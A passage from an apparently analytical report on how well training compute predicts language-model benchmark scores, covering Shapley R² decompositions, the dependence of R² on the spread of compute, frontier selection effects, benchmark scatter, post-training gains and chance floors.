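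A shared slope is right only if families respond to compute in the same way, which Ruan and colleagues' lines seem to contradict. But with so few models per family, a slightly wrong shared slope can give better predictions than separate slopes that are mostly noise.

### How many kinds of capability grow with compute

Zhang and colleagues repeated the principal component analysis on their leaderboard data. The first three components again accounted for about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. The 98th-percentile curves for the other two were almost flat.

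Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, report that the second and third components also generally follow straight lines within a family. Both findings can be true because the second component in their analysis measures the balance between skills, with positive weights for mathematics and programming and negative weights for commonsense tests. If one family shifts towards mathematics as its models get larger and another shifts away from it, each can follow its own line while the overall trend is flat. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues mostly looked at post-trained models.

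A single capability score therefore reflects most of the effect of pretraining compute, but not all the differences between developers. Ho and colleagues estimated one capability number for each of 179 models from 38 benchmarks, then compared the benchmark scores it predicted with the actual scores. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A developer term from a regression on one benchmark includes such specialization, so it can give inaccurate predictions for another.

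## How much of the difference in scores compute explains

In Mertens and colleagues' regression on 809 models, training compute, release period and developer together explain about half of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores (R² = 0.526, measured in log-odds). It is difficult to separate their contributions because newer models tend to have more compute and some developers mostly release large models.

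### Dividing R² among overlapping variables

Suppose a fit on compute alone has an R² of 0.40, a fit on release date alone has 0.20, and a fit on both has 0.45. The separate figures add up to 0.60, which is 0.15 more than the joint fit, because compute and date partly account for the same variation. If compute is added first, it raises R² by 0.40 and date then adds 0.05, but if date is added first, it raises R² by 0.20 and compute then adds 0.25.

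Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that simple decompositions often depend on the order in this way, and that their parts may not add up to the whole. The Shapley decomposition solves both problems by averaging over all possible orders.

| Order | Gain from compute | Gain from date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
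| Date first | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.45 |

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace its use on R² to work by Lindeman and colleagues in 1980, and say that researchers in other fields rediscovered it several times under different names.

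Three variables have six possible orders. Compute comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two, once after period and once after developer. Its share is therefore

(1/3)·R²(compute)
+ (1/6)·[R²(compute, period) − R²(period)]
+ (1/6)·[R²(compute, developer) − R²(developer)]
+ (1/3)·[R²(all three) − R²(period, developer)]

The regression represents period with two variables and developer with twelve, one for each category other than the baseline. Mertens and colleagues report a single share for each group of variables. They used a command for the statistics program Stata, described by Wendelspiess Chávez Juárez in *SHAPLEY2*, that can treat a group of variables as one.

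*Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit* (Huettner and Sunder, 2012) defends the Shapley rule by proving that it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the full R², a variable never loses share when its contributions grow, and two interchangeable variables get equal shares.

But a variable can get a share even if it has no effect of its own. Suppose scores depend only on compute, with a correlation of 0.6, and compute has a correlation of 0.5 with release date. Date then has a correlation of 0.3 with scores because newer models tend to have more compute. R² is 0.36 for compute alone, 0.09 for date alone, and 0.36 for both. The Shapley shares are 0.315 for compute and 0.045 for date, so date gets an eighth of the total although it makes no difference between models with the same compute. Huettner and Sunder caution that the method doesn't identify causes when the variables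 overlap.

### The shares for MMLU-Pro

Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 from major developers. Across these two samples and the two halves of the smaller one, Mertens and colleagues attribute 3% to 10% of the variation to shared progress, 14% to 34% to the developer, and the remaining 32% to 47% to the individual model.

In the full sample, the developer's share is about 14%, which leaves about 7% for shared progress. Among the major developers, the two shares add up to about 19%. The highest developer share, 34%, must therefore come from one of the halves, where there are only 61 models.

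Small samples make this share look larger than it is. Adding a variable to a regression never lowers R², and even a meaningless one usually raises it a little. On average, k meaningless variables fitted to n models produce an R² of k/(n − 1). The developer terms number six in the half with less compute and nine in the other, so in these samples they would account for about 10% and 15% of the variation by luck alone. The usual correction is the adjusted R²,

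1 − (1 − R²)·(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

| Models | Coefficients besides the constant | R² | Adjusted R² | Left with the individual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 15 | 0.526 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 122 from major developers | 12 | 0.637 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Major developers, 61 with less compute | 9 | 0.683 | 0.63 | 32% |
| Major developers, 61 with more compute | 12 | 0.614 | 0.52 | 39% |

After the correction, the regression explains about as much of the variation in scores among the 61 largest models as in the full sample. The correction assumes that the models are independent, so it is too small for a sample with several versions of the same base model.

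Mertens and colleagues call the variation in scores specific to each model "model-specific technology", and attribute it to experimentation, fine-tuning and specialization. But errors in the compute figures also make this share look larger and compute's share look smaller. If the figures are typically off by a factor of three, a fit on compute alone with an R² of 0.32 would have had an R² of about 0.43 with exact figures.

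The published shares have no margins of error. Huettner and Sunder suggest estimating these with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples of the data. They did this for a regression of wages on education, experience and other variables, with 850 workers and an R² of 0.501, both close to the figures for MMLU-Pro. Education and ability accounted for about 17% of the variation in wages, with a 90% interval from 14% to 20%. The margin for compute's 32% is probably wider than three points either way, because 809 related models carry less information than 850 separate people. To show this, a bootstrap would have to draw all the models that share a base model or developer together, instead of one model at a time.

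### Why R² depends on the spread of compute

For a straight-line fit on compute alone, R² is

b²·var(x) / (b²·var(x) + var(ε))

where x is log10 of compute, b is the slope, and var(ε) is the variance of the residuals. The top of the fraction grows with the variance of x, so R² depends on which models the researcher includes, even if the relationship between compute and scores stays the same.

If R² is 0.32 and the total variance is 1, compute accounts for 0.32 of the variance and the residuals for 0.68. Halving the spread of compute divides its variance by four, so compute then accounts for only 0.08. The residuals still contribute 0.68, so R² falls to 0.08/0.76, or about 0.11.

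| Spread of log compute | Variance due to compute | Residual variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 1.28 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Original | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Half as wide | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| A quarter as wide | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The slope and typical residual are the same in every row, so the fit predicts a new model's log-odds equally well in all four cases. A researcher could raise R² from 0.32 to 0.65 just by adding enough very small and very large models to double the spread.

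This makes it hard to say why compute's share is higher among the major developers. Mertens and colleagues suggest that leaving out small developers, many of them non-profit, removes idiosyncratic differences between models, which would mean a smaller var(ε) in the formula. The slope is also steeper for the major developers, at 0.89 instead of 0.79. With the same spread of compute and the same residuals, the steeper slope would raise R² from 0.32 to about 0.37. The rest of the difference could come from smaller residuals, a wider spread of compute, or both.

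The formula also explains why splitting the sample by compute raises the shares of the other variables. Each half covers a narrower range of compute, so period and developer account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

### The 80–90% figure for leading models

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance among the highest-scoring (frontier) models. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary of the study by the group that carried it out, repeats the figure and describes this share as "explained by scale alone". The wording suggests an R², but the figure comes from splitting up the log-odds of a single model and could be calculated even for a model far from the curve.

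Mertens and colleagues calculate compute's share by dividing the compute part of the regression by the sum of the compute, period, developer and residual parts, leaving out the constant. This gives 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

The answer depends on the unit of compute, which they don't state for this calculation. The compute part is the slope times log10 C, and for Llama 2 70B log10 C is 23.9 in FLOP but only 5.9 in units of 10^18 FLOP. In the larger unit, the published coefficients reproduce the published shares:

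| Part of the log-odds | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.789 × 5.9 = 4.66 | 0.789 × 9.6 = 7.57 |
| Shared progress | 0 | 0.69 |
| Developer | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Individual model | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| Total | 6.06 | 8.60 |
| Compute's share | 77% | 88% |

The same unit also nearly reproduces the reported result for the smallest models from major developers that reach a corrected score of 15%. With it, compute's share falls by 26.3 percentage points between Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B, compared with the 26.6 that Mertens and colleagues report. They evidently used units of 10^18 FLOP, which is also the most likely unit for their printed MMLU-Pro curve.

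The 88% is compute's share of the difference between GPT-4.5 and a hypothetical early model, trained by a small developer with 10^18 FLOP, whose predicted score is 0.1%. Other choices of starting model are just as reasonable and give different shares.

| Starting point (FLOP) | Compute's share for Llama 2 70B | Compute's share for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 95% |
| 10^18 | 77% | 88% |
| 10^21 | 62% | 84% |
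| 10^23 | 34% | 78% |

Compute's share is above three quarters for GPT-4.5 in every row, so the conclusion that compute matters most for this model is fairly robust. For Llama 2 70B, the share ranges from a third to nearly all. The share is higher for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B in every row, as Mertens and colleagues found.

### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

Comparing two models avoids the problem because the starting point cancels out. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues split this increase into the same four parts. They also did the split without the LifeArchitect compute estimates, using DeepSeek-V3 (73.2%) as the final model.

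| Part of the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Change calculated from the two scores | +2.5 | +1.8 |

The first column adds up to 2.6 because of rounding. Compute contributes more than the whole rise. Adding 2.9 to the log-odds of Llama 2 70B would give it a score of about 89%, higher than GPT-4.5 reached.

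The difference between the two models' residuals, −1.3, offsets much of this. Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers picked the models. The best model in a group is likely to have an unusually high residual, especially if the others have similar amounts of compute. GPT-4.5 had such a large lead in compute that it could come first even with a negative residual.

Errors in the compute estimate change how the total is divided between compute and the individual model, but not the total itself. If OpenAI used only a quarter of the compute listed for GPT-4.5, the part due to compute falls from +2.9 to +2.4 and the part due to the model rises from −1.3 to −0.9.

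The slope matters even more. Training compute differs by 3.7 orders of magnitude between the two models, so the 95% range for the slope, 0.41 to 1.17, puts compute's contribution anywhere from +1.5 to +4.3. With the slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found for the larger models of major developers, compute contributes about +1.7, roughly two thirds of the rise. Compute alone can therefore account for all the progress at the frontier at the average slope, but not at the slope estimated from the larger models.

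The parts in the second column add up to +1.2, but Mertens and colleagues print a total of +2.5, the same as in their main table. Both are wrong, because the two scores give a total of +1.8. The error may be in the part attributed to the individual model. With the coefficients of the main regression, that part is −0.1 instead of −0.7, and the parts then add up to +1.8.

The +1.5 for compute matches the compute figures in the data, but it includes the probable overcount for DeepSeek-V3. If only the active parameters count, compute's contribution falls to about +0.5 at the same slope, and more than two thirds of the improvement would have come from better methods. A refit with corrected figures would also change the slope, so +0.5 is only a rough estimate. Still, compute's dominance at the frontier is much less certain for models with published token counts than for GPT-4.5.

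### Why other studies report a much higher R²

Pimpale and colleagues fitted straight lines through frontier models to predict two measures of general capability, rather than the benchmark scores themselves. One measure is the first principal component of the benchmark scores. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. The researchers fitted each measure against scaled compute and against release date, and they report an R² of at least 0.91 for all four lines.

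The choice of models accounts for part of this. The frontier leaves out every model that one with less compute outscored, so its points can never fall as compute rises. Even scores that have almost nothing to do with compute produce a neat line, as in this invented example with eight models at equal steps of log compute:

| Step of log compute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
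| Score | 40 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 15 | 55 |
| On the frontier? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A straight line through all eight points has an R² of 0.03. A line through the four frontier points has 0.99.

Scores clearly do rise with compute in the real data, so the trend is not only this artefact. If the scores of 38 models had no connection with compute, the rule would leave about four models on the frontier on average (the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to 1/38). On MMLU-Pro, it leaves 11 of the 38 in Pimpale and colleagues' data. But the 0.91 measures how closely the record holders follow a line, and we can infer little from it about how far a typical model will be from that line. The two capability measures agree less well with each other (R² of 0.74), although both are supposed to reflect the same underlying ability.

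Compute and date both fit the scores so well that we also can't attribute the differences to either one. If two variables each have an R² of 0.91 on the same models, adding one to the other can raise R² by at most 0.09, because the total can't exceed 1. Each variable's Shapley share would be between 0.455 and 0.50. Pimpale and colleagues chose a separate frontier for each variable, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly to their data, but the overlap between what compute and date explain must be large.

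*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a LessWrong forum post, compares training compute with task length instead of benchmark scores. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human. The post plots the logarithm of these lengths against the logarithm of training compute, using Epoch AI's compute estimates. The slope was 0.694, so ten times the compute went with tasks about five times as long, and R² was 0.73. Release date correlated better with task length than compute did.

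The writer points out that the slope includes improvements in method. Qwen2 72B, for example, had about the same training compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks. Such improvements accumulate over time, which helps explain why date was the better predictor. Training compute also gives an incomplete picture of newer models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct answers. One commenter noted that two of these models, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie above the line through the GPT models.

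Another commenter, who writes as a member of the team behind the METR data, attributes the result partly to the choice of models. The team had filtered for frontier models, and the commenter expects that compute would correlate much better with task length if the data included efficiently trained models of all sizes. Selecting the best models at the time of release favours date because it guarantees that performance rises with date. Pimpale and colleagues' rule favours whichever variable they use to define the frontier for the same reason. The filter also removes small models released at the same time as large ones, and those models would show the effect of compute separately from that of date.

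The fit is much closer when restricted to the GPT models, and ten times the compute then goes with tasks only 3.2 times as long. But this fit has four points, and a straight line through four points has an average R² of one third even when the two variables are unrelated, so a high value here is weak evidence.

These figures cannot be used to rank the studies by how well compute predicts performance, because the studies differ in the outcome, the choice of models and the range of compute. Differences in range alone can produce large gaps between the figures. With the same slope and residuals, an R² of 0.32 would become 0.73 if log compute were spread 2.4 times as widely, and 0.91 if it were spread 4.6 times as widely. A fair comparison would have to use the same models or compare the typical size of the residuals on a common scale.

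## Which benchmarks follow compute closely and which scatter

Zhang and colleagues tested the same open models on all six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the scatter can be compared across benchmarks. A model that lies r below one of their 98th-percentile curves adds 0.02·r to the loss, plus a little from the smoothing. Dividing the average loss by 0.02 therefore gives an upper limit on the average distance between the models and the curve.

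The third column below applies this to the leaderboard's models from October to December 2024, averaged over eight ranges of compute. The last column covers only base models and gives the share of cases in which a model scored lower than the next smaller one.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average distance from the curve, at most | Larger base model scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 35 points | 36% |
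| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 31 points | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 20 points | 33% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 18 points | 29% |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 14 points | 31% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 12 points | 27% |

Scores on IFEval and MATH Level 5 scatter far more around the fitted curves than scores on the other four benchmarks. GPQA scores lie close to their curve partly because nearly all the leaderboard's models score only a little above the 25% expected from guessing, which leaves little room for them to differ.

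The last column understates how well compute predicts scores, because neighboring models often have similar compute and scatter can easily outweigh a small advantage. If base models scatter around their trend by 0.3 in log-odds and the slope is 0.79, a model with twice the compute of another would score lower 29% of the time, while a model with ten times the compute would score lower only 3% of the time.

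MATH Level 5 also stands out less in this column. Base models are out of order on it about as often as on MMLU-Pro or MUSR, although with 30 pairs of models each percentage would have a standard error of about eight points. If base models are out of order no more often on MATH Level 5 than on other benchmarks, much of its extra scatter must arise after pretraining.

### Similar slopes, different scatter

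Epoch AI ran its own tests on MATH Level 5 and GPQA Diamond and compared the scores with its compute estimates. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models struggle to beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond. Some, such as Mistral 7B at 14%, score below chance because they fail to parse the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 they rise by about 17 points, but the trend is much noisier.

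The 12 and 17 points are not directly comparable, because 12 raw points on a four-option test become 16 after correction for guessing. MATH Level 5 requires a worked-out answer, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score and the 17 points need no correction.

| Benchmark | Rise per tenfold increase in compute | The same rise, corrected for guessing | Scatter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | About 12 points, above 10^24 FLOP | About 16 points | Lower than on MATH Level 5 | Epoch AI |
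| MATH Level 5 | About 17 points | About 17 points | 186-fold gap in compute efficiency | Slope from Epoch AI, scatter from Mertens and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.79 in log-odds | Up to 20 points | 41-fold gap in compute efficiency | Mertens and colleagues |

The three benchmarks have similar slopes after the correction. A gain of 16 or 17 points in the middle of a sigmoid corresponds to a slope of about 0.65 to 0.7 in log-odds, close to the 0.79 for MMLU-Pro. The same gain lower on the curve corresponds to a steeper slope. For example, a rise on GPQA Diamond from 37% to 49% is 0.9 in log-odds after correction.

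The table gives the gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the 41-fold gap means that a typical model performs as if it had 4.3 times more or less compute than it did. For a model with a predicted MMLU-Pro score of 30%, this gives a range of about 21% to 41%. The 186-fold gap on MATH Level 5 corresponds to a typical factor of 7.7.

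A flatter slope also makes these gaps larger. If the MATH Level 5 slope is 0.68, the rough figure implied by Epoch AI's 17 points, the spread in log-odds is about 1.5 for MATH Level 5 and 1.3 for MMLU-Pro. If the slope were 0.56, the two spreads would be equal. MATH Level 5 therefore does scatter more, but probably by less than the ratio between 186 and 41 suggests.

Mertens and colleagues also find that compute's share of the top model's score fell slightly over time on MATH Level 5, from 75% to 73%, but rose on MMLU-Pro, from 77% to 88%. These percentages depend on the unit of compute, but the opposite trends fit the view that developers found other ways to improve their models' mathematics.

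Even on GPQA Diamond, single models can be far from the trend. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V2 scores 42% with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1-405B scores 51% with 3.8 × 10^25. The group's trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute would put GPT-4 16 points ahead of DeepSeek-V2, but GPT-4 scores 9 points lower.

### Two analyses of Epoch AI's data

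Zhang and colleagues later analyzed frontier models using data from Epoch AI and reached a different conclusion about mathematics. They report that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but showed no pattern on MATH Level 5 or on a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

The second half of this claim is hard to check. The accompanying graphs show three other benchmarks (AIME 2025, MMLU and MMLU-Pro), with scores from the websites Artificial Analysis and LifeArchitect. They do suggest that competition mathematics scatters more, since the loss around the curve is 0.0087 for AIME 2025, about twice the 0.0042 for MMLU and 0.0045 for MMLU-Pro. By the same conversion as before, models lie on average at most 44 points from the AIME curve and at most 23 points from the other two.

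The two analyses agree on GPQA Diamond but disagree on MATH Level 5, for at least three possible reasons. One is the mix of models. Epoch AI's trend describes models released up to about October 2024, while Zhang and colleagues wrote in February 2026. By then, developers had released many models with extensive training in mathematical reasoning. The developers of most leading models had also stopped publishing their compute, so a recent model with known compute was likely to be a mid-sized open one.

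The bias from release dates, given by the formula b + δ·s, can differ greatly between benchmarks because δ, the advantage of later models in log-odds, differs so much. Zhang and colleagues estimate the top score of a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, an increase of 6.2 in log-odds, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, an increase of 1.8.

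Suppose the true slope b is 0.7 and the share of later models falls by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, so s is −0.2. With δ = 1.8, the pooled slope is 0.34, so scores still rise visibly with compute. With δ = 6.2, it is −0.54, and the largest models appear to be the worst. These values of δ describe the best models. Typical models improved less, but a δ of 3.5 is enough to reduce the pooled slope to zero.

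The methods also differ, since Epoch AI's figure is an average trend and Zhang and colleagues fit a curve along the top of the data. A few small models with excellent mathematical training can lift the low-compute end of such a curve close to the maximum, leaving it almost no room to rise. The sigmoid also can't slope downwards, so it is flat where the best scores fall as compute increases.

Compute may therefore still help with mathematics even though the curve on MATH Level 5 is flat. A researcher could test this by fitting only models released in the same year with the same type of post-training. If the slope returned to about 0.7, the mix of models would explain the flat curve.

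### How much post-training adds

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of post-training in two ways. The first is the gap between a base model's score and the 98th-percentile curve for post-trained models at the same compute. The second, the lift, is the difference between a base model's score and the best scores among its own post-trained versions.

By both measures, post-training adds the most on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and much less on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MUSR. This pattern holds across the whole range of pretraining compute. IFEval and MATH Level 5 also have the widest scatter in the first table.

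Each benchmark's pattern has a plausible explanation. IFEval mostly tests whether post-training has taught a model to follow instructions. A base model may have learned what a 200-word summary is and still not write one when asked. On MATH Level 5, a model has to write a long chain of steps without a mistake, and developers can train this directly on problems with known answers. MMLU-Pro depends more on facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining.

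In a pooled fit, versions of the same base model appear at the same training compute, and their scores spread more widely on benchmarks where post-training matters a lot. Llama 2 70B Chat is 4.8 log-odds units below the attainable score at 10^24 FLOP on MATH Level 5, but only 1.7 below it on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing.

The lift uses the best of many attempts, so it exaggerates the benefit of post-training most on benchmarks where the attempts differ widely. Part of the contrast between MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro may come from this selection. The gap for Llama 2 70B Chat doesn't depend on choosing that model's best version, although the attainable score does involve selection.

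Post-training can also reveal a benefit of size that doesn't appear in base scores. On MUSR, Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models were not clearly better than smaller ones, but the best post-trained scores rose with the number of parameters. The larger models may have learned more in pretraining but needed post-training to use it.

Which models a researcher should fit depends on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, base models' scores are a reasonable guide to scores after post-training, since the two are fairly close. On IFEval or MATH Level 5, a curve through base models mainly describes how well models perform before post-training. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, who found that training models on the test task before testing them makes their scores look more predictable. This removes one source of scatter, but the scores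 no longer measure the models as their developers released them.

### Small models near the ceiling

The estimates for a 13-billion-parameter model also show how much larger models could improve on each benchmark. The smaller model can reach an estimated 94% on MATH Level 5, so a larger one could gain at most six points. On MMLU-Pro the estimate is 52%, which leaves up to 48 points to gain.

Zhang and colleagues produced these estimates in response to Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between scale and capability is becoming less predictable. They marked every model with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best smaller model released by then. Such models were common on MATH Level 5 but less common on MMLU-Pro, where large models kept an advantage. They concluded that whether bigger models are better depends on the task, and that post-training doesn't remove the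 advantage of size on tests of knowledge.

The 94% comes from a fitted formula with no published margin of error, so it is a rough guide to what small models can do. The same researchers give only 54% as attainable on MATH Level 5 at 10^24 FLOP, which is about the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The figures differ because the 54% comes from a curve fitted to all release periods together, while the 94% applies to the most recent models. Scores on this benchmark improve so quickly that a single curve for all periods is out of date for new models.

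A benchmark near its ceiling also hides differences between models. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the same collection as MATH Level 5, with scores on AIME 2025. If both benchmarks follow sigmoids in compute, the log-odds on one should be a straight line in the log-odds on the other. Writing x for the MATH-500 score and y for the AIME score, the two sigmoids are

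ln(x / (1 − x)) = a₁ + b₁·log10 C

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a₂ + b₂·log10 C

Solving the first for log10 C and putting it into the second gives a line with slope b₂/b₁. The fitted line is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = −3.32 + 1.14·ln(x / (1 − x))

| Score on MATH-500 | Predicted score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 87% |

An increase from 90% to 99% on MATH-500 corresponds to a gain of 56 points on AIME 2025. A graph of MATH-500 scores against compute would look almost flat in that range, even if the models were improving as fast as ever.

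Log-odds correct for this flattening in principle, but in practice they magnify the noise. At a score of 99%, two more mistakes in 500 problems lower a model's log-odds by 0.34, which at a slope of 0.79 is equivalent to dividing its compute by 2.7. At a score of 50%, two more mistakes are equivalent to reducing its compute by about 5%.

Leaked questions can raise a model's score regardless of its training compute. To look for leaks, Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after 6 February 2025, which could have seen the AIME 2025 problems in training, scored higher on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 results predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones did score slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers found no clear evidence of leaks but couldn't rule out a modest effect. The test also can't detect leaks of MATH-500 itself,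 because that benchmark is older than all the models.

### Chance floors and short tests

Pooled data mix the effects of floors, short tests, post-training and release date, but a controlled experiment can isolate the first two. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 small models with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP to compare ordinary language models, which produce text from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in a flexible order. For each combination of ten designs and five budgets, they tested the model size with the lowest loss on eleven benchmarks. None of the models had post-training, and the researchers counted the answer to which a model assigned the highest probability, so formatting errors couldn't lower its score.

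Three of the eleven benchmarks turned out to be useless at this scale:

- On WinoGrande, where a model decides which of two nouns a sentence refers to, accuracy stayed at chance. It was 50.8% at the largest budget, and guessing earns 50%.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy fell as compute rose. One possible reason is that "yes" is the more common right answer, so a weak model that nearly always chooses it can beat a slightly better one that has begun to use the passage.
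- On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, accuracy did rise. But COPA has only 100 questions, and the standard error of a single score was 4.8 points, compared with at most 2 points on every other benchmark.

The 4.8 points come from the formula for the standard error of a share, √(p(1 − p)/n), with a score of 64% and n = 100. Because COPA has two options, correcting for guessing doubles both the distance from chance and the error, so 64% becomes 28% with a standard error of 9.6 points. On the log-odds scale, the standard error is about 0.48. If COPA had MMLU-Pro's slope of 0.79, luck on these 100 questions would typically shift a model's apparent compute by a factor of four.

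GPQA Diamond has a milder version of the same problem. Epoch AI's uncertainty for each score is typically two to three points, while a tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of about 12 points. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B have the same compute estimate but scored 38% and 45%, with uncertainties of 3.7 and 2.3 points. The seven-point gap is about 1.6 times the uncertainty of the difference, so it could be due to chance.

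Wang and colleagues publish every score for the eight benchmarks they kept. Each of the ten designs has four steps from one budget to the next, which gives 40 steps per benchmark. The table shows how many of those steps lowered the score.

| Benchmark | Task | Score from guessing | Average score at 10^20 FLOP | Average rise since 6 × 10^18 FLOP | Falls in 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a scene | 25% | 35% | 6.7 points | 0 |
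| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | About 0% | 30% | 13.4 points | 1 |
| ARC-easy | School science | About 25% | 40% | 6.6 points | 2 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 50% | 63% | 5.6 points | 3 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 25% | 71% | 9.1 points | 7 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | 25% | 31% | 3.3 points | 10 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 33% | 38% | 2.1 points | 11 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts | 25% | 28% | 1.9 points | 13 |
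| Average of the eight | | | 42% | 6.1 points | 1 |

Scores fell most often on the three benchmarks where they were closest to chance. On OpenBookQA, the models gained only about half a point per step, while its 500 questions give each score a standard error of about two points, so it is unsurprising that scores fell in a third of the steps. HellaSwag scores are also only ten points above chance, but they never fell because the benchmark has about 10,000 questions, which reduces the standard error to around half a point.

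Models that differ widely in loss can have similar benchmark scores when those scores are near chance. At the smallest budget, the ordinary design and the plain diffusion design had almost the same average accuracy, 36.5% and 36.3%, although the diffusion design needs roughly 15 times as much compute to reach the same loss. At the largest budget, where it needs about 13 times as much, the models were far enough above chance for their accuracies to differ, at 44.5% and 40.9%.

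The largest of these training runs used only about a ten-thousandth of the 10^24 FLOP at which GPQA Diamond scores begin to rise. But the floor affects any benchmark that is too hard for the models in the sample, and forecasters often care most about those benchmarks because they measure skills that models don't have yet.

### Why an average is smoother than single benchmarks

Across the eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues kept, scores fell in 47 of 320 steps, or 15%. Their average fell in only 1 of 40 steps. The average is smoother because the benchmarks' random errors partly cancel out, while their shared trend remains.

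To put this in numbers, suppose that k benchmarks rise with compute at the same rate, that each has a residual variance of s² around its trend, and that the correlation between the residuals of any two benchmarks is ρ. The residual variance of the average is then

s²·(1 + (k − 1)·ρ) / k

If a fit on a single benchmark has an R² of 0.30, the same trend has the following R² for averages:

| Number of benchmarks in the average | R² with unrelated residuals | R² with a correlation of 0.2 |
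|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Residuals are partly correlated across benchmarks, because models from a developer with better training data score higher than their compute suggests on many benchmarks at once. Averaging over enough benchmarks removes nearly all of the uncorrelated part of the residuals but not the shared part, so even an average of a hundred benchmarks leaves a good deal of scatter around the trend.

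Averaging is one reason fits to capability scores look much better than fits to individual benchmarks. It partly explains why Ruan and colleagues found nearly straight lines for their main capability score.

The precision of a benchmark average depends on which benchmarks it includes and how they are weighted. Wang and colleagues calculate that COPA, if included, would account for about two thirds of the random variation in an average of nine benchmarks. The other eight typically have a standard error of 1.2 points each. Adding COPA would raise the standard error of the average from about 0.4 to 0.65 points. Giving less weight to short tests such as COPA would avoid this.

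They also dropped WinoGrande and BoolQ because scores on them didn't rise with compute. That is sensible for comparing designs, since such benchmarks can't distinguish better models from worse ones. But it makes the average of the remaining benchmarks a poor test of whether benchmarks in general follow compute, because only those that did were included.

Averaging also hides when models acquire particular skills. Suppose three tasks each have a steep curve, with a slope of 5 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, and models reach 50% on them at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

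| Compute (FLOP) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| 10^24 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 10^25 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% |
| 10^26 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

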